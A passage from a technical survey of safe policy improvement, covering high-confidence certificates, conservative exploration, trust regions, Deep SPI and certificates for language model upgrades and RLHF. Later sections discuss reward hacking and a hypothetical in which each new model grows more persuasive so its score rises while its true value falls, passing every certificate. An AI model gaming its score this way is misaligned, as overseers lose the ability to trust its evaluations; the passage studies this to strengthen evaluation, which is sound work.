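*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to a simulated car. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, proposes each candidate policy. The loop accepts the candidate if a 90% bootstrap lower bound on the candidate's return exceeds the current policy's estimated return. Each round adds 39 drives, a third for training and the rest for testing. Whenever the loop accepts a policy, it discards all logged drives.

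Hu and colleagues tested two emergencies, a truck cutting in and a car ahead braking hard. The final return was 45% higher than PPO's in the first and 108% higher in the second. It also rose steadily during training, while PPO's fluctuated. They describe this as guaranteed monotonic improvement at a confidence level of 0.90, but that level applies at best to each update separately.

### How errors and slack add up

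The original paper on Daedalus bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds by min(1, 2δ). Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to min(1, kδ), the sum of the chances of error in each round, capped at 1. If errors in different rounds were independent, the chance would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. Thomas leaves open whether that smaller figure holds, since the rounds share training data.

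| Rounds | Corrected bound at δ = 0.05 | If errors were independent | δ per round for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 0.001 |

After 50 rounds at δ = 0.05, there is no overall guarantee, and assuming the rounds are independent would hardly help. The count k includes every test, so k = 50 even if only three of the tests led to a release.

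Lowering δ to 0.001 is practical with the concentration inequality, which then needs about twice as many runs per round. The t-test needs about 3.5 times as many and relies on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where it is least reliable. With 2,000 bootstrap resamples, the lowest 0.1% consists of two averages, so the bound depends on very few of them.

An organisation that does not know how many rounds it will run can allow an error probability of δ/(j(j + 1)) in round j, so that the total never exceeds δ. With δ = 0.05, the concentration inequality needs about three times as many runs in round 50 as it would for a single test.

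Slack adds up too if each round compares the candidate with the previous policy. If each round allows a loss of up to ζ, k rounds allow a total loss of up to kζ. With a baseline that earns 0.40 and a slack of 0.05, eight certified steps could reduce the return to zero. Comparing every candidate with the original baseline keeps the total slack at ζ, but later rounds can then lose earlier gains. Setting ζ = 0 and comparing with the latest policy avoids both problems but requires more data per step.

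Certified gains add up in the same way. If each of 50 rounds certifies a gain of 0.01 over the previous policy with δ = 0.001, the total gain is at least 0.5 with 95% confidence.

With fresh test data, the candidate does not depend on the runs that test it, so each round's certificate is valid on its own. But the chance of error still adds up over the rounds. Sequentially valid tests, such as the betting method described earlier, stay valid when the same candidate is checked repeatedly, but each new candidate is a new claim and needs its own share of δ. A sequential test also doesn't help if its past data shaped the candidate.

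### Actions that drop out of the log

Even if every certificate is correct, the loop can get stuck. A policy that stops using an action also stops collecting data on it.

Suppose a clinic gives an old treatment to 80% of its patients and two newer ones, X and Y, to 10% each. The true cure rates are 0.50 for the old treatment, 0.70 for X and 0.75 for Y. In a log of 2,000 patients, X and Y have 200 patients each, and there is about a 13% chance that Y looks worse than X. If it does, the clinic may certify a switch to X for everyone, which raises the true cure rate from 0.545 to 0.70. No one receives Y after the switch, so Y still has only 200 entries however many rounds follow. The clinic stays at 0.70, because even if those 200 patients had been cured at the true rate of 0.75, Hoeffding's margin of about 0.10 would be too wide to certify that Y beats X.

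Even when the original baseline tried every action, repeated steps can remove some actions from later logs, which limits further improvement. SPIBB delays this because it keeps using rarely logged actions. Mixing each new policy with the last one also delays it. With a weight of 0.25 on the new policy, an action that no new policy uses keeps 75% of its probability each round, but only about 6% of its original probability remains after ten rounds.

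### Spending part of the return on exploration

Another solution is to allow a limited loss for the sake of learning. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. A bandit is a decision problem without states, in which each round consists of one choice and one reward. If the default choice earns μ₀ on average, and μ(s) is the average reward of the option chosen in round s, the constraint is

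μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t for every round t.

Here α is the share of revenue the company will risk. Each use of the default adds αμ₀ to an exploration budget. The algorithm finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward, which favours options that are good or little known. It then calculates a lower bound on the budget left after trying that option. If this bound is not negative, it tries the option. Otherwise, it uses the default.

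With α = 0.1, the algorithm can first experiment in round 10, after using the default nine times. At first it assumes that an unknown option might earn nothing, so it can experiment in only about a tenth of the rounds. As evidence accumulates that an option is good, trying it uses less of the budget, so the algorithm can explore more often.

Wu and colleagues measure the cost by the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. With K alternatives and n rounds, the regret is at most of order

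√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the usual cost of learning. The second is the price of the constraint, and it doubles when the company halves α. A simpler strategy, which uses only the default until the budget can cover all later learning, multiplies the first term by about 1/(αμ₀) instead. At α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5 that is a factor of 20. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a price of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the constraint has to hold only at the end.

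This approach avoids both kinds of accumulation. The confidence bounds hold in all rounds at once with probability 1 − δ, and a single allowance α covers the whole history. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the constraint to choices whose expected reward depends linearly on known features, such as a customer's characteristics. But the constraint limits only the cumulative loss. With α = 0.1, after 900 rounds of the default, the allowance would cover 100 consecutive rounds that earned nothing. A website can recover from that, but good results for earlier patients would not justify a hospital treating the next 100 badly.

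Decisions with lasting consequences make the problem harder. In a bandit, returning to the default always rebuilds the budget, but in a Markov decision process, an experiment can lead to a state from which even the baseline does badly. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares the expected total reward of the sequence of policies used so far with what the baseline would have earned if used from the start. It uses expected rather than actual rewards because even the best policy can fall behind through bad luck.

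The algorithm proposes an optimistic policy and uses it only if the constraint would still hold under a pessimistic estimate of that policy's reward. Otherwise it runs the baseline for a while and learns from those data too. Over T steps, the regret is of order √T, the same as without the constraint. The algorithm may run the baseline for up to order √T steps. When the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, the number of runs that use the baseline grows only with the logarithm of T.

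The result for tasks without restarts assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, so it does not cover tasks where harm can be irreversible. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether this assumption is necessary. They tested the algorithm on ordering stock for a warehouse, where the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The algorithm never violated the constraint in 100 repetitions. The unconstrained algorithm learned faster but often violated the constraint in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps. In the experiment, they re-evaluated past policies with newer data to estimate the budget better, which the regret proof does not cover.

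### From conservative policy iteration to trust regions

Other methods try to make each update small enough to be safe. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) uses the term "monotonic improvement" for the requirement that no new policy performs worse than the last. The idea goes back to conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced in 2002.

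Conservative policy iteration mixes a new policy π′ into the current policy π with weight α, as in the held-out test. The benefit of better decisions is proportional to α. The mixture also visits different states, where π′ may do worse, but the possible harm from this is proportional to α². A standard form of the bound is

J(mixture) − J(π) ≥ αA / (1 − γ) − 2α²γε / (1 − γ)².

The advantage of π′ in a state is how much more one decision by π′ earns than one by π, if π makes all later decisions. A is the average advantage over the states that π visits, and ε is the largest absolute advantage in any state. If A is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement.

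The bound allows only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and A = 0.1, the best α is about 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is about 0.0013. Reaching a gain of 10 would take about 8,000 such steps, even if A did not shrink. The bound also assumes that A is known, and estimating it takes data. Thomas and colleagues tested conservative policy iteration in a four-by-four gridworld and found that making a single change took more runs than their plots covered. They note that the method's analysis was meant to explain how it scales to larger problems, not to give a practical guarantee.

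Papini and colleagues account for estimation error in policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction estimated to improve performance. They bound how sharply performance can curve as the parameters change and how noisy the estimated direction is. They use these bounds to choose the step size and the number of runs per update so that each update improves the policy with high probability. Near a good policy, the possible gain is small, so distinguishing it from noise takes many runs.

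Trust-region methods limit the distance between the old and new policies instead of fixing a mixture. The best known, trust region policy optimisation (2015), has a theoretical bound similar to the one above, but that bound permits only very small steps, so the practical algorithm uses a looser limit. PPO (2017) simplifies this further by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, though it does not forbid such a change. Both methods also estimate advantages from samples with neural networks. Limiting the step size still makes training more stable, but with these approximations neither method guarantees that every update is an improvement, as PPO's fluctuating results in the driving experiment illustrate.

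### Deep SPI

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, try to recover a guarantee for neural networks that learn a model of the environment while they act. Such a model is accurate only where the current policy goes, so a new policy that goes elsewhere may rely on rewards that the model predicts but the environment does not give.

Their method, DeepSPI, limits how much each update can change an action's probability:

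2 − C ≤ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ≤ C, with C between 1 and 2.

With C = 1.1, an action's new probability is between 90% and 110% of its old one. An action can become rare but never disappears, and an action that starts at zero stays at zero. Delgrange and colleagues prove that if the initial policy uses every action, repeated updates within this limit never lower performance and eventually reach the best possible policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, exact advantages and training data from every state. Rare actions are a problem in practice, though not when advantages are exact, because an action that starts at 25% and shrinks by a tenth at each update is down to about 0.13% after 50 updates.

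A second theorem concerns the learned model. It guarantees

J(new) − J(old) ≥ Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(old) − ζ,

where Ĵ is performance in that model and

ζ = H · (L_R/γ + K·L_P) · [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ].

H is the average length of an episode under the old policy. L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states on the old policy's data, K measures how sharply values change between similar states, and D is the largest ratio between new and old action probabilities. Unlike the count-based bounds, this one does not need accurate predictions for every state and action, but it does require D to stay below 1/γ.

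At γ = 0.99, that limit is about 1.01. If D is 1.005 and episodes last 1,000 steps, keeping ζ below 1 would require a combined prediction error of about three millionths. Delgrange and colleagues also give a version with a failure probability, for models with finitely many internal states. In the same example, with δ = 0.05, reducing its sampling error to 1 would take more than 300 billion logged steps.

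DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and DeepMDP on 57 Atari games, which were made less predictable by repeating the previous action 30% of the time. DeepMDP learns a similar model, but changes to its internal representation can push the policy beyond the limit. Each DeepSPI run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO.

However, these experiments used γ = 0.99 and allowed a change of 10%, so C was 1.1 and the second theorem does not apply. Like PPO, the algorithm also discourages larger changes but does not forbid them. The scores therefore show that the ideas behind DeepSPI help with learning, but they are not evidence for a certificate. DreamSPI, a variant that trains the policy inside the learned model, is closer to what the theorem describes. It learned in several games but had a lower median score than the other methods.

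A small maze shows one of DeepSPI's advantages more directly. Two cells look equally good under the initial policy, which always moves right, but moving up is very good in one and very bad in the other. PPO's network gave both cells the same representation, and its policy scored about 4.8, while DeepSPI represented them differently and scored about 8. This experiment did use a step limit based on 1/γ.

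### When the environment changes

A loop that runs for months relies more on the assumption that conditions stay the same than a single test does. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees become only approximate if the environment changes, and note that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason.

A fixed threshold can then reject an improvement or accept a policy that is worse than the baseline. Suppose the baseline cured 60% of patients when the loop began. If bacteria become resistant and the baseline now cures only 50%, the test would reject a new policy that cures 55%. If the disease becomes milder and the baseline would now cure 70%, the test would accept a policy that cures 65%.

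Using only recent data reduces this problem but makes the estimates noisier. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a month and cure rates can drift by half a percentage point a month. With one month of data, the standard error of a cure rate near 50% is about 1.6 points. With four months it is 0.8 points, but the cure rate may have drifted by 2 points since the oldest records, and adding still older records eventually makes the estimate worse.

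The hospital could also keep treating a randomly chosen share of patients under the baseline policy. Changes that affect both groups equally would then cancel out in the comparison, and the log would continue to cover the baseline's actions. But the patients on the baseline would miss out on any improvement, and the comparison would still apply only to the period in which the hospital collected the data.

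## Certificates for language models

Developers often replace language models, and each time they need to know whether the new model is worse than the one in use. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its policy is the probability it gives to each next token. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Alternatively, the state can be the prompt and the action the whole answer. The baseline is either the model in use or the model that training started from, which is usually called the reference model.

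This setting is simpler than medicine in one respect. When the model chooses a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, so nobody has to estimate transition probabilities within a single answer. The uncertainty is in the reward, which should measure how good the answer is.

### Counts and importance weights

SPIBB changes an action's probability only if the log contains enough examples of it in the same state. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens, so almost every state in a log of conversations occurs only once. SPIBB would therefore copy the old model nearly everywhere. Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with a measure of similarity in their helicopter task, but similar texts can require opposite answers, as when two questions differ only by the word "not".

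The worst-case difference from the baseline carries over better to language models. Because the transitions are known, the set of compatible environments becomes a set of reward functions compatible with people's ratings. Nobody can search that set exactly for a large network, but the chi-square methods described below rely on similar pessimism.

Unlike hospitals, developers can calculate importance weights exactly, because they can compute the probability that each model gives to any answer. But each token counts as a decision, so the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the length of the answer, as *VESPO* (2026) notes. If the chi-square divergence between the two models is 0.01 at each token, independently across 1,000 tokens, the average squared weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. In that case, 10,000 logged answers carry less information than one fresh answer from the new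 model. With a divergence of 0.001, they would carry as much information as about 3,700 fresh answers.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the same problem in training, where whole-answer weights vary too much to use directly. Training methods therefore limit the ratio at each token or replace the product of these ratios with their geometric mean. Both changes introduce bias, so they are unsuitable for the test itself.

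Developers may not notice when importance weighting fails. A common check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative as the weighted ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that importance sampling failed for language models even when this number looked adequate, because the old model had rarely produced the kinds of answers that the new one favours. The check can miss this problem because it uses only the weights of logged answers.

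### Comparing two models on fresh answers

For single answers, developers can avoid importance weights. They can run the new model on 10,000 prompts and score the answers without showing them to any user, whereas a hospital cannot try an untested rule on patients. The held-out test of Thomas and colleagues then becomes an ordinary comparison of the old and new models' scores.

Both models answer the same n prompts, and each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. The difference in score on one prompt lies between −1 and 1, so with average difference X̄, Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

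X̄ − 2√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.024, so an average improvement of 0.03 certifies a gain of about 0.006. The margin does not depend on answer length, model size or training method. But the prompts must be a random sample of those the model will receive in use, and the developer must not have used them to train or choose the model.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) extends this comparison to several groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages. Each group has its own tolerance, which corresponds to the slack ζ. The developer releases the new model only if it passes the test in every group, and otherwise keeps the old one. Each test can use the full δ, because a model that is worse than the old one by more than the tolerance in some group can be released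 only if it passes that group's test, which happens with probability at most δ.

Testing several candidates still requires dividing δ among them. In a simulation with 100 harmful candidates, dividing δ reduced the share of trials that released a harmful candidate from 97.5% to 3.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also examine a weaker rule, which releases the new model unless a test detects harm. If the new model is worse by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, the weaker rule releases it with probability 56%, while a rule that requires evidence of no harm releases it with probability 0.08%. In a simulation with 32 groups and 512 prompts in each, the weaker rule released a harmful model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the stricter rule. The harm in that simulation was small, a loss of 0.022 in one group against a tolerance of 0.02. But the weaker rule is still unsuitable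 for a certificate, because noisier data make it easier for a model to pass.

The stricter rule requires a lot of data. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, if the new model is exactly as good as the old one and the tolerance is 0.02, a 90% chance of passing requires about 53,000 prompts with one group, or about 85,000 prompts per group with 32 groups. In their digit-recognition experiments, the procedure kept the old model every time, even when average accuracy had improved, because there was too little test data. They did not test it on language models.

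*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of answers that people have to check. If the old and new models give the same answer, they score the same whatever the correct answer is, so only disagreements need checking. If the models disagree on less than 2% of inputs, their accuracy differs by less than 2 percentage points, so no checking is needed when a drop of 2 points is acceptable. In tests that included language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, 56% of harmless updates passed without any checking. Where checking was necessary, it took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when inputs were labelled at random.

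However, the language models in these tests only sorted texts into categories. Two models rarely write the same long answer word for word, so on open-ended writing tasks they would disagree on nearly every prompt and the saving would disappear. Balachandran's theory also excludes scores that depend on a judge's opinion.

A higher average can also hide new mistakes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies negative flips, which are questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the new one 85. If 10% of the old model's correct answers flip, the new model gets those 8 questions wrong but gets 13 right that the old one missed. It passes a test that compares averages, but a user who relied on those 8 answers is worse off.

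### When the score is wrong

Comparing two models on 10,000 prompts means scoring 20,000 answers. Developers often use another language model or a network trained on human ratings to do the scoring, and the certificate then applies to that judge's average score.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, 95% confidence intervals computed from uncalibrated judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. More prompts would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong number. The paper proposes obtaining trusted scores for a small share of the answers, using them to calibrate the judge, and checking for each model whether the calibration still holds. This check is needed because a new model may give more of the answers that the judge overrates.

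*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that models trained on pairwise comparisons to score harmfulness tend to react to alarming keywords instead of what an answer means. The paper's scoring model agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. If scores are yes-or-no and the errors in the remaining 8% all favour the new model, they could raise its average by up to 0.08, more than three times the margin of 0.024.

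### A high-confidence test in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a safety test on held-out data.

1. Raters compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness.
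2. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmfulness comparisons train a cost model C. The cost model treats the probability that raters find answer y more harmful than answer y′ as 1/(1 + exp(C(y′) − C(y))).
3. The language model learns to maximise the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold τ.
4. The trained model answers held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The developer releases the model only if the t-test's upper bound on its average cost is at most τ. Otherwise the result is "no solution found".

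The estimate in step 3 adds a wider margin than the test does, to allow for the repeated use of the training data.

The experiments compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost without a margin or a final test. They used three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. GPT-4 compared the answers of two Llama versions, one trained with each method.

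| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 new prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 new prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Prompts about eight kinds of harm | 28% | 55% | 17% |

HC-RLHF did better in each comparison, although 46 wins against 29 is only borderline evidence. In single training runs at five thresholds from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met every threshold, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12.

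The experimenters checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 0.1. It never returned a model that broke the cost limit. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so they only just support the guaranteed maximum of 10%. Every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would stop a bad model.

The guarantee covers the average output of the learned cost model, not actual harm. If the cost model scores a politely worded dangerous answer as harmless, the answer counts as harmless in the certificate too. Testing on more prompts would not reveal the error, because the same cost model would score the answers.

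The threshold τ also has no fixed meaning, because the comparisons determine only differences in cost. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but a language model with an average cost of −3 would then average 2 and fail at τ = 0. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits these terms. Testing the difference in average cost between the new model and the baseline would solve this, since any added constant cancels.

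HC-RLHF does not quite meet the definition of safe policy improvement, because it compares cost with a fixed threshold and does not test helpfulness. A certified model could therefore be less helpful than the one it replaces. HC-RLHF also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and this assumption fails if they learn to rephrase harmful requests. The t-test is only semi-safe, but the paper also gives a version for bounded costs that uses Hoeffding's inequality.

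Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, come closer to the original condition. Their method uses only comparisons to limit the probability of returning a policy worse than the initial one under the unobserved true reward. They tested it on simulated control tasks, not language models.

### Rare harms and good averages

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost permits serious failures. If 99 prompts have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is below a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

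Two more recent methods constrain more than the average, and both compare the new model with the reference model. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) calculates how much less likely the new model is to give the desired answer to each safety prompt, and requires this loss to stay below a limit on most prompts. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs, aiming for a model that exceeds every cost level no more often than the reference model does. Both methods constrain training, so a certificate would still need a test on new prompts.

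Such a test has limited power to detect rare harms. If none of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a model that gives a million answers a day would give about 300 harmful ones.

### Staying close to the reference model

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training maximises the average of

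r̂(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where r̂ is the learned reward for answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β), so an answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero.

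The KL penalty is a softer version of SPIBB's rule of copying the baseline. But SPIBB fixes probabilities specifically where data are scarce, while the KL penalty doesn't depend on how many ratings support a learned reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of up to e¹⁰, about 22,000. If the reference model gives some answer once in 100,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores that answer 1 and every other answer 0, the answer's probability rises to 18%.

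If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score can fall by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the new policy and the old one, whatever the errors in the reward model. To limit the loss to 0.02 with this bound, the divergence over a whole answer must be at most 0.0008, which leaves little room for improvement. Choosing a value of the penalty weight β does not guarantee such a small divergence, so the KL penalty alone does not provide a certificate.

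The theory of the training algorithms doesn't fill this gap. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) observes that most existing guarantees either ignore the quality of the starting model or cannot rule out poor results from a good starting model. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that existing training methods do not explicitly check whether an update improved the policy. It adds a retrospective check that uses the measured improvement to accept or correct updates, but this check is not a certificate with a stated δ.

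### Chi-square regularisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty based on the chi-square divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common. In the earlier example, this method would raise the overrated answer's probability to only about 9 in 100,000.

A problem with four possible answers illustrates the difference. The table shows this problem with 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.05. The comparisons have about a 14% chance of containing neither B nor C, in which case the reward model may confuse the two, as it does here.

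| Answer | Probability under reference model | True reward | Learned reward | Probability with KL | Probability with chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.999 |
| B | 0.00005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.00005 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.4999 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Average true reward | 0.25 | | | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The new policy is worse than the reference model with the KL penalty, but twice as good with the chi-square penalty. In this example, doubling β to 0.1 would fix the KL version, raising its score to 0.49. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that sometimes no value of β works well for KL.

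Their theorem compares the new policy with every other policy π at once. With probability 1 − δ and a suitable β,

J(π) − J(new) ≤ constant · V e^(2R) · √( C ln(|Π| / δ) / n ),

where n is the number of comparisons, R the largest reward, V a bound on the range of rewards that the policies imply, and |Π| the number of policies that training could produce. C is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the answers that π gives, and measures how poorly the reference model covers π. For the reference model itself C is 1, so the new policy is "never much worse" than the reference.

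This guarantees safe policy improvement, but it is not usable for a large model. With a billion 16-bit parameters, R = 1 and V = 2, a slack of 0.1 would require about 2 × 10¹⁴ comparisons even if the unspecified constant were 1. This estimate is crude because it counts every possible setting of the parameters, and a finer analysis might show that far fewer comparisons are enough. The theorem also assumes that people's choices follow the same formula as in step 2 of HC-RLHF, applied to the true reward.

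C is also the average squared importance weight of π. If a better policy differs from the reference model by 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens, C is again about 21,000, and the bound is 145 times as large as it is for the reference model. The theorem is therefore much better at protecting the reference model's performance than at guaranteeing large improvements.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea without further training. Best-of-N, a common method, generates N answers and returns the one a learned reward model scores highest. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy first rose with N and then fell, because a larger search finds more answers that the reward model overrates. The accuracy of the paper's chi-square version did not show this decline.

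The paper also proves a limit for all methods of this kind. If the reward model's typical error on the reference model's answers is ε, then for some problems every method falls short of a policy with coverage C by at least ¼ε√C. With ε = 0.01 and C = 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25, however much computing the method uses.

### Calibrating a new model against a trusted one

*Conformal Policy Control* starts from a trusted model, whose risk is already acceptable, and a new model that somebody has trained in any way. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

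min( π_new(y | x), β π_trusted(y | x) ),

where β is now a cap on the ratio between the two models. Suppose the trusted model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With β = 2, the combined policy gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With a small enough β, it is the trusted model.

The method chooses β by starting low and raising it step by step. At each step, it estimates the combined policy's risk by reweighting the trusted model's logged answers, and adds an allowance for one unseen answer with the worst possible outcome. It stops before the total exceeds the user's limit α. The expected loss is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one logged answer were different. This guarantee holds on average over possible logs, so it does not give a failure probability δ for a single release.

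In one experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens in a simplified version of molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the design rules. The method kept this share near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The exact weights required too much computation, so the experiment used approximations that the theorem does not cover. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the ratios between the models vary far more, and the search would probably stop close to the trusted model.

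### Agents that act in the world

Sampling new outputs from a model is harmless only while those outputs have no effect. An agent that sends emails, changes files or places orders has to act before anyone can score the result. A developer can test it in a simulated environment, but the certificate then applies only to the simulation. The developer can instead use logs of the old agent, but this brings back the problem of long runs.

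If an agent writes 10,000 tokens in a task and the divergence is 0.01 per token, the average squared weight is about 10⁴³. Much of this variation is irrelevant because many different texts lead to the same action. If only the agent's 50 actions affect the outcome, and the divergence between the two agents' choices is 0.04 per action, the average squared weight is about 7. The developer would have to estimate the probability of each action, for example by sampling many continuations from both models at each logged step, and account for errors in those estimates in the certificate.

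Learning from such logs may be easier than testing on them, as in the earlier example of a ten-stage treatment. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies logs in which people rate or compare only whole runs. Its guarantee depends on how well the log covers a good policy's individual states and actions, not on how often it contains that policy's complete runs.

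## Whether guarantees relative to a baseline can serve systems beyond human ability

A certificate of safe policy improvement puts a lower bound on the new policy's performance but no upper bound, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the policy. A hospital can certify a treatment rule without knowing why the rule helps, as long as it can measure how patients do. In principle, a developer could do the same for an AI system that acts in ways no person ever has. The hard part is collecting data on the new actions without causing the harm that the certificate should prevent, and scoring the results correctly. How hard this is depends on whether the baseline is a person or an earlier AI system.

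### People as the baseline

If the log records what people did, the guaranteed minimum is human performance, and gains can come only from actions that people sometimes took. A system could still outperform every expert by making the best choice that any expert has made in each situation. In the earlier example of a ten-stage treatment, the baseline earned 5 on average, but its log contained enough information to learn a policy that earned 10. However, a system could not learn from such a log to use a drug that nobody has tried.

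Developers can also let a system try new actions but penalise it for moving away from human behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how staying close to a weak reference policy limits performance, while a smaller penalty lets the learner exploit errors in the reward. Human behaviour is a weak reference in the tasks where an AI system could exceed people most.

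### The previous model as the baseline

If each new model is certified against the previous one, both the guaranteed minimum performance and the range of actions covered by the data can rise. Once a certified system is in use, its log includes actions that no person took, and the next version can build on them. If every certificate is correct and allows no loss in performance, the tenth model is at least as good as the first, although the chance that at least one certificate is wrong grows with each step. A series of these steps could start at human level and end far above it.

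A guarantee relative to a baseline still requires someone to score the results. AI already exceeds experts in parts of mathematics, where computers can check the results. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), for example, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with the company's AI, Claude. Most work has no such check. The effects of an economic policy may take years to appear, and experts who could not have designed the policy may misjudge it in the meantime.

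Suppose each new model is more persuasive than the last, so its score is 0.02 higher even though the true value of its work is 0.01 lower. After ten certified steps, the score is 0.20 higher and the true value 0.10 lower, yet every certificate is correct because it guarantees only that the score did not fall.

Keeping each model close to the previous one gives limited protection. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that closeness limits how much the rate of reward hacking (exploiting errors in the score) can change. The rate stays low only if the previous model's rate was low. For example, a KL divergence of 0.1 between two models allows a hacking rate of 0.1% to rise to about 3.7%, and a rate of 20% to rise to about 40%.

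Repeated steps also weaken the tie to the original model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines training that periodically replaces the reference model with the latest one. In theory, k stages of this training lead to the same policy as a single stage with a KL penalty k times weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of about 22,000 in one stage and about 10¹³ in three. In the experiments, however, these resets produced a significantly higher true reward than a single stage did. The theory does not explain this, so small steps may work better in practice than their formal guarantee suggests.

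### The case for comparing with a trusted policy

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) starts from the problem that nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so designers cannot simply program an agent to avoid them all. Comparing the agent with a trusted person requires no such list, because an agent that never does what the person would never do also avoids harms that nobody has described.

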